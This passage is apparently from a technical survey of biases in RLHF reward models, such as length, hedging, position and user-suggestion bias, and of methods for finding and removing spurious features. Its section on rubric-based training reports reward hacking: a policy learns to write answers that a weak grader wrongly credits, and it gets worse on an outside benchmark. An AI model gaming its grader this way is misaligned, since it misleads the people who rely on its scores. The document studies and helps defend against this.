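One experiment compared six ways of combining five evaluators, using checked answers to grade-school maths problems. None was reliably better than the plain mean at picking correct answers. The mean of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single evaluator did on average. The test was limited because the small language model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time.

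### Biases in current reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a version of the padding test described earlier on five reward models. They took questions with known answers and changed length and other properties while keeping correctness fixed. Three of the reward models are Skywork models that share a training procedure but start from different language models. The fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa.

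To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues took grade-school maths problems and generated a correct solution of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 and a padded correct one of about 477. A reward model unaffected by length should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often with and without padding. All five models failed this test. DeBERTa did no better than chance with the unpadded solutions but usually ranked the padded ones above the incorrect ones. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias, so padding the correct solution made them more likely to score the incorrect one higher. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected it.

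A simple correlation would have missed the reversal. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of these newer models, still tended to give longer answers higher scores across the varied answers in RewardBench2, a standard benchmark (correlation 0.27). The longer answers there may have been better in other ways.

Fein and colleagues tested expressed certainty by beginning some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and others with "The answer is". A reward model may reasonably score a direct correct answer above a hedged correct one, but it should score both above any incorrect answer. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. When both answers were incorrect, all five models tended to score the direct one higher, although the hedged one would be less misleading.

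In a related test, they added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. Ideally, high confidence would score highest only when the model had identified the right answer, but the correlation between the two was at most 0.35.

To test the effect of position, they moved the correct answer among the four options of a multiple-choice question. They also listed the options in running text with the correct one first or last. The effect ranged from 2% to 28%.

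To test agreement with the user, they kept only questions that the reward model answered correctly without a hint, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. The table shows how often each model gave its highest score to the suggested answer, along with the confidence correlations.

| Reward model | Followed an incorrect suggestion | Followed a correct suggestion | Correlation between confidence label and correctness |
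|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | 0.00 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 0.18 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 0.35 |

Since the models had already answered these questions correctly, a correct suggestion should have left their accuracy at 100%. DeBERTa's accuracy fell to 60.2%, so a change in the user's message alone can change how it ranks answers. Some of the errors after incorrect suggestions may have the same cause, but this cannot explain the errors of AllenAI-Llama-8B, which followed almost all correct suggestions and most incorrect ones.

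The evidence on writing style is weaker because Fein and colleagues did not hold correctness fixed. They measured how likely each of ten language models was to write a given answer, compared with the other nine, and correlated this with the reward model's score for the answer. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models. These reward models may favour the style of certain language models, or those models' typical answers may differ in quality.

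### Finding spurious features without a list

All these tests began with a property the researchers already suspected. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method for finding biases that nobody has named in advance. It takes 50 pairs of answers, scores them with the reward model, and generates possible explanations for why one answer in each pair scored higher. It keeps an explanation as a possible bias only if people preferred the other answer and editing the answers in both directions changes the scores as the explanation predicts. Another language model then merges and filters the remaining explanations.

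The edits matter because a language model can easily generate a plausible explanation unrelated to how the reward model computed the score. A drawback of the first condition is that the method will discard length as an explanation if people also favour long answers, since the reward model's scores will then match their preferences.

Other methods search the training data. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a text's internal representation into a small number of active features. It found that a few interpretable features account for most of the preference signal in seven datasets. This somewhat supports the sparsity assumption, although the finding concerns what predicts the labels, not what people want. The paper also distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure, which depend on which features vary in it, from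 those the raters express.

A model may not use a pattern that is present in its data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model propose surface patterns as short computer tests, such as whether a text contains the word "never". They kept the patterns that predicted the labels in two separate samples, then edited them out of texts to see whether a trained classifier's predictions changed. When two classifiers were trained on the same data to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa relied on six. Ravuru and Srivastava also found spurious correlations in the preference data of RewardBench2, but did not test whether a reward model relied on them.

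### Too many features or biased labels

These biases have two possible explanations. The comparisons may be too few, or too similar to one another, to show which of many features people care about. Or people may have chosen answers for being long or confident. In that case, the reward model has learned the labels correctly, and more data of the same kind would only reinforce the bias.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for weighing the two. It compares people's and reward models' judgments of the same controlled pairs of answers. For each of five features, a language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewritten versions avoids mistaking side effects of rewriting for effects of the feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and their majority choice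 counted as the human preference. All four reward models were trained on the same collection of comparisons.

The training labels explain the bias toward list formatting well. When only one answer in a training comparison used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. On the controlled pairs, the reward models scored the list version higher 89.5% of the time and disagreed with the majority of people in only about 15% of cases.

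For jargon and vagueness, however, reward models and people disagreed on more than half of the pairs. In the training data, raters had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. People chose jargon less often in the controlled pairs, so raters may have chosen the training answers that contained it partly for their other qualities. Across all five features, the correlation with people's choices on the controlled pairs averaged −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a reward model.

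These figures probably exaggerate how far the reward models depart from their labels. A reward model that exactly learned a 54.4% preference for jargon would add only 0.18 points for it. But if two answers differed in nothing else, the one with jargon would score higher every time, and the test would record a preference of 100%. Policy optimisation also amplifies small preferences, because it reinforces whatever raises the score, however slightly, so a large change in a policy's behaviour does not imply that the labels strongly favoured it. The people who judged the controlled pairs also differed from those who labelled the training data, so some of the gap could reflect different tastes.

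The policies trained by Eisenstein and colleagues support both explanations. Every reward model in the ensemble led to longer summaries, and the labels at least favoured that direction, since preferred summaries in the human data were slightly longer than rejected ones. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, yet three of the five reward models, and the ensemble, led the policy to write lists about half the time. The labels do not appear to have favoured lists, and the effect depended on the random seed, which suggests that the data did not determine how the reward models should score them.

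The Skywork models also show that labels are only part of the explanation. Two of them have 8 billion parameters and went through the same training procedure, but one followed incorrect suggestions 30.8% of the time and the other 23.7%. Their confidence correlations were 0.35 and 0.18. These differences must come largely from their base language models. But all three Skywork models shared the tendency to follow incorrect suggestions, which could come from the labels, pretraining or both.

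The question is open for expressed certainty because Fein and colleagues compared the reward models with a ranking of their own, not with human judgements of hedged and direct answers.

More informative experiments would train several reward models on growing amounts of the same data and ask the original raters to judge pairs that differ in only one feature. The table shows what each explanation predicts. It splits the first explanation in two because features that always occur together cause a different pattern from a simple shortage of comparisons.

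| Source of the bias | Reward models with different seeds | More comparisons of the same kind | Raters judging pairs that differ only in the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few comparisons | biases vary in size and direction | biases shrink | no consistent preference |
| Features that always occur together | biases may agree | biases remain | no consistent preference |
| Labels that reward the feature | biases agree | biases remain | a preference like the reward model's |

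Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that the labels are at fault. The raters' judgements are stronger evidence, but they show only what raters choose, which may differ from what they want. Researchers could give one group of raters the correct answers and another group none. If only the second group favoured confident wrong answers, the bias would come from raters' inability to check the answers.

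## Limiting in advance what the reward may depend on

When two features always occur together in the comparisons, no analysis of those comparisons can show which one people care about, but the people can often say. In feature restriction, engineers use such outside information to fix or narrow the reward's inputs before or during training. An l1 penalty also produces a reward with few features, but it selects them by how well they predict the labels, so it can keep a spurious feature and discard a causal one.

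The argument for feature restriction has three premises:

1. Someone can name the features on which the true reward depends.
2. The system can measure those features accurately, even in behaviour that optimisation produces.
3. The list leaves out nothing that the true reward needs.

If all three hold, training has fewer weights to determine, and a policy earns no extra reward by changing a feature outside the list. The learned reward can still be wrong. The feeding robot's reward model misused a causal feature, and named features can be correlated just as unnamed ones are.

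### Scoring named qualities

*Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) replaces the unnamed features of a language reward model with 14 named ones. Thirteen are qualities such as helpfulness, factual correctness and readability, and the last is the answer's length. A language model reads the question and the answer and scores each quality from 1 to 10. The researchers rescale every feature to the same mean and variance, then fit a logistic regression that predicts which of two answers people preferred from the differences between their features. The reward is a weighted sum of the 14 rescaled features.

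By Cover's count, a reward with 14 weights can fit half of all possible sets of labels for 28 comparisons, and chance fits quickly become rare as comparisons are added. Compositional models trained on separate data gave consistent scores once each had more than about 500 comparisons. Scores from standard reward models differed much more, especially with little data.

Go and colleagues tested two versions, one with GPT-3.5 as the scorer and one with the smaller Flan-T5-XL. The standard reward model was Flan-T5-XL with a single output, fine-tuned on the comparisons. To measure overoptimisation, they used a reward model trained on a larger dataset as a stand-in for the true reward and had it supply the labels. They then used each trained model to pick the best answer from larger and larger sets, and checked whether the stand-in's score rose with the trained model's. In a separate test, Claude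 2 compared the best of 16 answers with a random one from the same 16.

| Reward model | Rank correlation with true score, HH-RLHF | Same, SHP | Wins against a random answer, HH-RLHF | Same, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualities scored by GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Qualities scored by Flan-T5-XL | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Standard | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The GPT-3.5 correlations come from milder optimisation, because cost limited that version to selecting from 16 answers per prompt, compared with up to 256 for the others. Each answer needs 13 separate scores, so the full experiment with 25,600 answers would have taken 332,800 calls to GPT-3.5. On SHP, the difference between the Flan-T5 version's win rate and the standard model's is within the margin of error. A standard reward model trained on much more data won 82.9% of the time on HH-RLHF, so collecting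 more comparisons can produce a similar gain.

Dividing quality into parts may not account for most of the improvement. When Go and colleagues kept only the helpfulness score from Flan-T5-XL, the win rate on HH-RLHF was 70.7%, about three quarters of the way from the standard model's win rate to that of all 14 features. With a single feature, the regression can only decide whether more of it is better or worse, so the language model's general knowledge, not the human comparisons, almost entirely determines which answer wins. Six features gave the highest win rate, 75.4%, but the standard errors of three to four points are too large to tell whether six features are better than one or 14.

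The named qualities also allow rival rewards, because most of them correlate positively. The Flan-T5 version weights readability at −0.120 and ease of understanding at +0.124, although the questions used to score them are nearly the same. These weights nearly cancel while the two scores move together, but a policy that learned to separate the scores could raise its reward by writing less readable answers. With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, both weights are positive.

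In this method, researchers name the features and a language model scores them, so mistakes by either can affect the reward. One example answer says that Lucifer is the morning star because it is the brightest star in the sky. The morning star is Venus, a planet, but GPT-3.5 scored the answer 0.84 standard deviations above average for factual correctness. Rewording the 13 questions did not significantly change the win rate, which suggests that the exact wording matters little. However, this test would not reveal an error that the scorer makes under every wording.

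### Finding the qualities automatically

Researchers may not think of every quality that matters. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to list them. GPT-4o compares each text with five others and proposes five properties that set it apart. The method merges duplicates and drops any property found in fewer than 5% of the texts. From the rest, it selects properties one at a time, each time adding the one that most helps a smaller language model predict the wording of the texts.

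This procedure uses the preference labels only to select its texts, 1,000 preferred answers from each dataset. It does not look for properties that separate preferred answers from rejected ones, so raters' biases have less influence on the choice of features. The biases can still affect the weights, which the later regression learns from the labels. The table compares the automatic lists with the 14 features from Go and colleagues.

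| Features | Accuracy, HH-RLHF | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Accuracy, SHP | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 chosen by researchers | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| 5 found automatically | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| 14 found automatically | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| 50 found automatically | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55.0% |

Adding features raised accuracy on held-out comparisons but did not improve the selected answers. On SHP, going from 14 features to 50 raised accuracy by 2.1 points and lowered the win rate by 13.5 points. Models trained on separate parts of SHP agreed most when they used five features. Bravansky and colleagues suspect that the larger sets let the model fit noise and spurious correlations. They give no margins of error for the win rates, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

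An automatically generated list also has flaws. A property that helps predict a text's wording may have nothing to do with the text's value, and the 5% threshold removes rare properties, which could include dangerous advice. Because all the texts were preferred answers, a defect that occurs only in rejected answers could not appear on the list.

Other methods work from the labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) extracts written principles from comparisons, and *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) computes the score from features that a sparse autoencoder finds inside the language model. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* finds that five to ten concepts account for much of the preference signal in six datasets. Short lists are easy to inspect, but if raters favoured long answers, length will be on the list, and someone still has to decide whether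 the reward should depend on it.

### Masks from instructions

People usually tell a robot what to do, and the instruction often reveals which parts of the scene matter. Language-guided abstraction uses a language model to pick out those parts. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a robot arm that hands someone a mug of coffee. Its reward model learns from demonstrations paired with instructions, rather than from comparisons. The input is 19 numbers: three for the gripper's position, nine for its orientation, and seven for the positions of the person, the laptop and the table.

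GPT-4o reads each instruction and marks every input as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0). For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask keeps only the positions of the gripper and the laptop. Training then minimises

(misfit to the demonstrations) + λ × sum over j of (1 − m_j) × |r(s with input j changed) − r(s)|,

where s is the robot's state, the change is a random amount between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is large if the reward responds to inputs that GPT-4o marked irrelevant. It constrains the reward on combinations of inputs that no demonstration contains, but only within about one unit of the data. The spinning Reacher arm moved much further than that from its training data.

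In simulation, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues defined 242 possible preferences by giving each of five properties, such as distance from the laptop, a weight of +1, −1 or 0. A reward model given the instructions but no masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations as one with masks to rank new trajectories equally well.

The penalty also tolerates mistakes in the mask. A simpler method sets every input marked irrelevant to zero. With perfect masks, both methods beat the reward model without masks. With GPT-4o's masks, the simpler method did poorly even with more demonstrations, probably because it had deleted inputs that mattered. The penalty leaves those inputs available, so the model can still learn to use one if the demonstrations clearly depend on it. This works only if λ is moderate, since a very large penalty effectively deletes the inputs.

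GPT-4o mostly made the safer mistake of keeping irrelevant inputs rather than dropping relevant ones. Given clear instructions about a single object, it kept all the relevant inputs, and 79% of the inputs it kept were relevant. Given vague instructions such as "Stay away", it kept 91% of the relevant inputs, and only 53% of those it kept were relevant. The researchers then had GPT-5 work out what the person meant by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path. This raised the share of kept inputs that were relevant to 71%, but lowered the share of relevant inputs that were kept to 88%.

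On a physical arm, the masked reward reduced regret by 44.8% compared with the reward without masks, and perfect masks raised the reduction to 59.4%. The arm only chose among recorded test trajectories, so the experiment did not show whether a policy could exploit the reward through behaviour outside that set.

### Reasons given with a choice

A rater can also state the reason for a choice. In the method that Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues call ReCouPLe, a neural network turns each trajectory into a vector φ, and a frozen language model turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. The reward is the inner product φ·θ. It splits into a part along the reason,

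(φ·ψ)(ψ·θ) / (ψ·ψ),

and a remainder. Training applies the Bradley-Terry model to the part along the reason, so that this part alone must explain the choice. A strict version also penalises any difference between the two trajectories' remainders. A looser version requires only that the part along the reason differ by more than the remainder does. A third term stops the part along the reason from taking over the whole reward.

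In the main test, a robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, and the larger one was always red. The reason given was always that the cube was larger. In a second task, the reason was the same but the larger cube was blue. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model still ranked two trajectories correctly. They repeated the test with camera images, and in another experiment they made the background colour the misleading feature.

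| Reward model | Larger cube, numerical inputs | Larger cube, images | Pushing task, background swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 54.0% | 16.7% | 23.3% |
| Two tasks, no reasons | 60.0% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 82.0% | 70.7% | 71.3% |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 63.3% | 43.3% | 79.3% |

Accuracy far below 50% means the reward model was relying on the colour. The strict version did better when one reason explained every choice, and the looser version did better in the pushing task, where reasons varied. In the first test, accuracy was still 78.3% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. Doubling the comparisons to 2,000 per task raised it to 91.3%, while reward models without this decomposition barely improved.

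The reason alone does not identify the causal feature. The network that produces φ is trainable, so within a single task it could learn to represent redness along the direction labelled "larger". A second task makes this harder because the same direction must now favour a blue cube. The method therefore benefits from tasks that differ in how the misleading feature correlates with the preferred choice. With four such tasks, a reward model trained without reasons had already learned much of the distinction between the causal and misleading features, and on one of the four it beat the strict version by 90.7% to 86.0%.

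A program generated all the reasons from the true reward, so they were always correct. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge that human reasons may be unreliable or expensive. Suppose a rater prefers a long answer because it looks thorough, but says they chose it for its accuracy. The stated reason may reflect what the rater wants better than the choice does. But if the network cannot detect accuracy, it can satisfy the training objective by representing length along the direction meant for accuracy.

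### Questions about single features

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) collects people's preferences about features as well as whole options. In its example, someone compares two mushrooms that differ in colour, shape, weight and other properties. The person says which mushroom is better, which colour, which shape and so on, then describes the features that mattered. Training gives equal weight to the mushroom choices and the feature choices.

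The method also uses the description to generate new comparisons. It assumes that any feature the person did not mention was irrelevant to the choice, so it swaps that feature's values between the two mushrooms and keeps the label. With five unmentioned features, swapping different combinations yields up to 31 additional comparisons from one answer.

These swaps can separate features that always move together. Suppose mushroom A exceeds mushroom B by one point on two features, and the person prefers A because of the first. The original comparison gives information only about the sum of the two weights. Swapping the second feature's values puts A one point behind on that feature, but A is still one point ahead on the first, and the label still favours A. For any given weight on the first feature, the two labels together are most likely when the second weight is zero.

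In simulations with six features, this method needed fewer comparisons to learn an accurate reward than learning from ordinary choices did, and its advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. It also did better in a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 had to work out the relevant features from people's written descriptions.

The extra questions make each comparison more work. Peng, Sun and colleagues tested this with 36 people, 12 for each type of question. Those who answered questions about every feature took longer and found the task harder than those who only chose between mushrooms. The group that also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase in time or difficulty. This is surprising, since they had more to do, and it may be due to chance with only 12 people per group. Participants received the reward function and learned to calculate each mushroom's score, so the study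 shows that people can report reasons they have been given, which is easier than explaining their own tastes.

If a person forgets to mention a feature that mattered, every swap of that feature creates a misleading comparison and pushes its weight towards zero. The method limits this damage by swapping only the values in the pair being compared, so a feature that is the same in both mushrooms is unaffected. The method also assumes that the person values each feature separately. Peng, Sun and colleagues give a counterexample in which someone prefers a football to a basketball but has no preferences about bounciness, colour or size. Swapping is also difficult in text, where it may be impossible to exchange the toxicity of two answers without changing much else.

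### Named features that a policy learns to fake

Measurements that are accurate before training may not stay accurate. The clearest evidence comes from rubrics, which are checklists written for a particular prompt. A language model grades whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The weights are set in the checklist rather than learned from comparisons, but a rubric also restricts the reward to named features. Because each prompt has its own rubric, one can reward brevity in a summary and another can reward detail in an explanation.

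In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they had three more capable models check each criterion for which the policy had newly earned credit, and counted how many of those credits all three rejected.

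With the weak grader, the share of false credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The most common error was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

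Distribution shift therefore affects named features too. Restricting the reward's inputs to these features prevents a policy from exploiting irrelevant properties directly, but the policy can still exploit them through the grader by producing text that the grader wrongly scores as having the named quality.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. In every run, the gap between the two probabilities was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the weak grader's scores kept rising almost to the end of training.

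### Too few features

The main objection to restricting features is that omitting a causal feature can do more harm than including an irrelevant one, as happened when Tien and colleagues left the food out of the inputs to the feeding robot's reward model.

For linear rewards, squared error scales as d/n, so including an irrelevant feature adds about 1/n, which shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Leaving out a causal feature of weight w instead adds about w²(1 − ρ²), however many comparisons there are. This assumes that the feature's differences have variance 1 and a correlation of ρ with the reward model's best estimate of them from the other features. With 10,000 comparisons and ρ = 0, leaving the feature out reduces the error only if its weight is below about 0.01.

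If ρ is 0.99 and w is 1, the omission adds only 0.02, so a test on held-out comparisons would hardly detect it. A policy that broke the correlation could then lose the full value of the feature. But the calculation also understates the harm from irrelevant features, because it covers only familiar behaviour. In Reacher, the small mistaken weights on velocity did almost no harm until the policy made the arm spin.

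Mahmoud and colleagues observed the effect of an incomplete list in language models. They had three language models compare the medical policy trained with the stronger grader to the model before training. When the judges saw the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

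A likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 8.6% went to checking facts or penalising undesirable content. Listing what a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. The evidence is correlational, with one training run per setting and language models as judges, but the pattern held in both subjects and with both graders.

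Even a complete list of criteria can fail if the reward adds them up. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. Suppose the critical criterion has weight 3 and five easy ones have weight 1 each. An answer that meets only the easy ones scores 5/8, while one that meets the critical criterion and one easy one scores 4/8. Engineers can instead group criteria so that an answer earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it.

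### Adding features when the list fails

One reply to the objection is to start with a short list of features and extend it when it cannot explain what people do. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) applies this to a robot that people correct by hand. If no weighting of the known features explains a correction, the robot asks for help. The person then guides the arm from places where the missing feature is strong to places where it is weak, such as from directly above a laptop to well away from it. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) has the robot estimate how well its features explain the person's input and ask for a new feature when that estimate falls below a threshold.

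This takes effort from the person. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a simulated teacher had to give ten such demonstrations for each missing feature. The study compared learners that had all the task's features, all but one, or none. When any were missing, a method that learned the reward from scratch outperformed both a method with a fixed list of features and the one that added features from demonstrations.

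A language model can take over the teacher's role. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) fit a reward using the current features and compute the trajectory with the highest reward. GPT-4o compares this trajectory with a human demonstration, names one feature that could explain the difference, and writes code to measure that feature. The process repeats until the two trajectories are close.

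In one simulated task, an arm had to carry a cup without passing over a laptop. This method scored 0.90 when the goal moved to a new place, on a scale from 0 for the worst trajectory to 1 for the best. Asking GPT-4o for all the features at once gave 0.53, because it tended to list many irrelevant ones. A reward that used the full state of 97 numbers scored 0.40, barely above the 0.37 for random choice. When the arm had to stay away from a person, the method did no better than having GPT-4o write the whole reward (0.66 against 0.67).

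The experiment also made it easier to decide when to stop, because the program compared the two trajectories using the true features. In practice, a robot still looking for those features would not know them.

Developers of rubrics have made similar proposals. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the criteria before training starts, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors. Revising them during training can address failures that nobody anticipated, but only if something outside the rubric identifies those failures as errors.

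All methods that wait for a failure add a feature only when the current list cannot explain the data. They therefore miss a feature if a listed one always accompanies it, because the list still fits the data. In the driving example, where dogs never appear without a person, nothing would prompt the car to ask about dogs until it encountered one alone.

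## Removing known spurious features and what takes their place

Engineers can also keep particular features from affecting a reward model's score without changing the model's inputs. They can add training data, change how the network represents an answer, or edit the finished model. All other features can still influence the score.

### Training on pairs that differ in one quality

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that adds synthetic pairs to the human comparisons. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of these qualities while changing as little else as possible. Crome labels each pair by the direction of the rewrite, so an answer with an added factual error is labeled worse than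 the original.

Crome also uses neutral pairs, which attach two existing answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so the label is a tie. For a score gap of Δ between the two answers, training minimises

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where σ(Δ) is the Bradley-Terry probability that the first answer wins. This loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by two points. Training therefore pulls the scores together, and nobody has to name the features in which the answers differ.

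The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, for Bradley-Terry reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers written for other questions.

| Training method | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparisons only | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
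| Crome | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Most of Crome's advantage over RRM comes from safety questions, and it does worse than RRM on both kinds of chat. A version of Crome that takes both answers as input together also beat the alternatives on 21 of 23 rewordings that keep an answer's meaning. Its accuracy still fell by about a fifth between the original benchmark and the reworded one, so much of the sensitivity to wording remained.

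GPT-4 compared the answers that Crome and the standard reward model each picked as the best of N. At N = 4, it preferred Crome's pick 28.1% of the time and the standard model's pick 13.9% of the time. At N = 32, the figures were 44.8% and 21.9%. Excluding ties, Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons at both values of N, so its advantage stayed about the same under stronger selection.

Srivastava and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that the error in the learned weights depends only logarithmically on the number of spurious features. The proof assumes that every feature is a yes-or-no variable, that the true reward is a sparse formula in the causal features, and that changing a causal feature does not change the spurious ones. Real rewrites often break the last assumption. For example, making an explanation clearer may also make it longer.

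The neutral pairs are meant to counter such side effects. The model is trained to give a long and a short version of an explanation the same score when both are paired with an unrelated question, so that it learns not to reward length alone. But it could instead learn to give all off-topic answers similar scores and still favour length in relevant ones. Versions of Crome trained without neutral pairs did worse on both benchmarks, which suggests that at least part of what the model learns from these pairs carries over to relevant answers.

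### Splitting the representation

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) change the network instead of the data. Their method, CausalRM, turns the last hidden layer into two vectors, one meant for causal features and one for everything else. The score is a weighted sum of the causal vector's entries, and the other vector has no direct effect on it.

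Several training terms shape the split between the causal and non-causal vectors. One penalises the causal vector for carrying more information than it needs to predict the labels. Another requires the two vectors together to reconstruct the hidden layer, so that the split doesn't discard information. A third trains a separate output layer to predict people's choices from the non-causal vector. The rest of the network is trained in the opposite direction, to remove from that vector any signal that helps the prediction.

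On maths problems like those in training, a policy trained with reinforcement learning against CausalRM reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 67.8% for one trained against a standard reward model and 66.9% before reinforcement learning. Training against a reward model that limited information but did not split it produced a policy with 48.0% accuracy, even though that reward model was only 1.8 points less accurate than the standard one on held-out comparisons.

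Yang and colleagues tested resistance to a spurious feature by adding the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a dialogue dataset's training data. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both preferred and rejected answers. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy was 11.4 points lower for the standard model and 1.7 points lower for CausalRM.

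The training objective does not explain this result. If the additions were independent, the answer with the planted opening was preferred in 94% of the training pairs where only one answer had it, so the opening predicted the labels very well. CausalRM removes predictive signals from the non-causal vector, and because the two vectors must together preserve the hidden layer, this should push the opening into the causal vector. The objective separates features by whether they predict the labels, and a spurious feature does predict them. CausalRM may resist some spurious features for another reason, such as how easily the network can represent them, and it may not resist others.

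### Nulling a direction in the hidden layer

A third approach edits a finished reward model. In the study that measured biases by changing one property of an answer at a time, Fein and colleagues also tried to remove them. For length, they took the average hidden vector of padded correct solutions, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents padding. They then replaced each answer's hidden vector h with

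h − α (p·h) p,

where α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 1 the new vector has no component along p, and the researchers call this nulling. To null several directions at once, they first make them perpendicular to one another.

The output layer computes the score as w·h plus a constant, so nulling lowers the score by α (p·w)(p·h). If the output layer gives the padding direction a weight of 0.5 and an answer's component along it is 4, nulling with α = 1 lowers the answer's score by two points. A small set of contrasting answers is enough to find the direction, and the reward model needs no retraining.

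Nulling worked well for length. In the older DeBERTa model, it cut the correlation between score and length on RewardBench2 from 0.61 to 0.07. Skywork-Llama-8B had given lower scores to correct solutions when they were padded, and there the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, as it should when nulling removes a penalty on length. When five reward models were each used to pick the best of 64 solutions to maths problems, nulling raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

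Nulling the direction for hedging made all five models more willing to accept uncertain answers. Afterwards, they favoured the direct wording on questions they had ranked correctly and the hedged wording on those they had ranked incorrectly. Nulling the direction for position significantly reduced position bias in three of the five models. None of the corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 by more than 0.8 points, but the formal test only ruled out a loss of more than five points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

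The right strength of nulling depends on the model. With labels of low, medium or high confidence, full nulling raised the correlation between label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Half-strength nulling left the correlation in Skywork-Llama-8B unchanged. In a model that already uses confidence sensibly, the nulled direction carries useful information, which nulling removes along with the bias.

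The researchers found no removal strength that reduced agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm. They judged the preference for particular language models' styles too closely tied to content for a single direction to capture.

### Finding and correcting biases together

Two tools from September 2026 combine finding biases with correcting them. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, prepare a set of edits for named features such as length, confidence and flattery. Each edit changes the output layer's weights from w to

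w − λ ((w·C) / (C·C)) C,

where C is the direction in the hidden layer that varies with the feature. With a linear output layer, this has the same effect on the score as nulling C at strength λ. The tool chooses the strength that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out comparisons by more than a set amount.

For a new dataset, the method selects edits without preference labels, by ranking features on how strongly the reward model's scores vary with each and how much each edit changes the scores. However, a high rank shows only that the model relies on a feature, which may not be spurious if people care about it in the new dataset.

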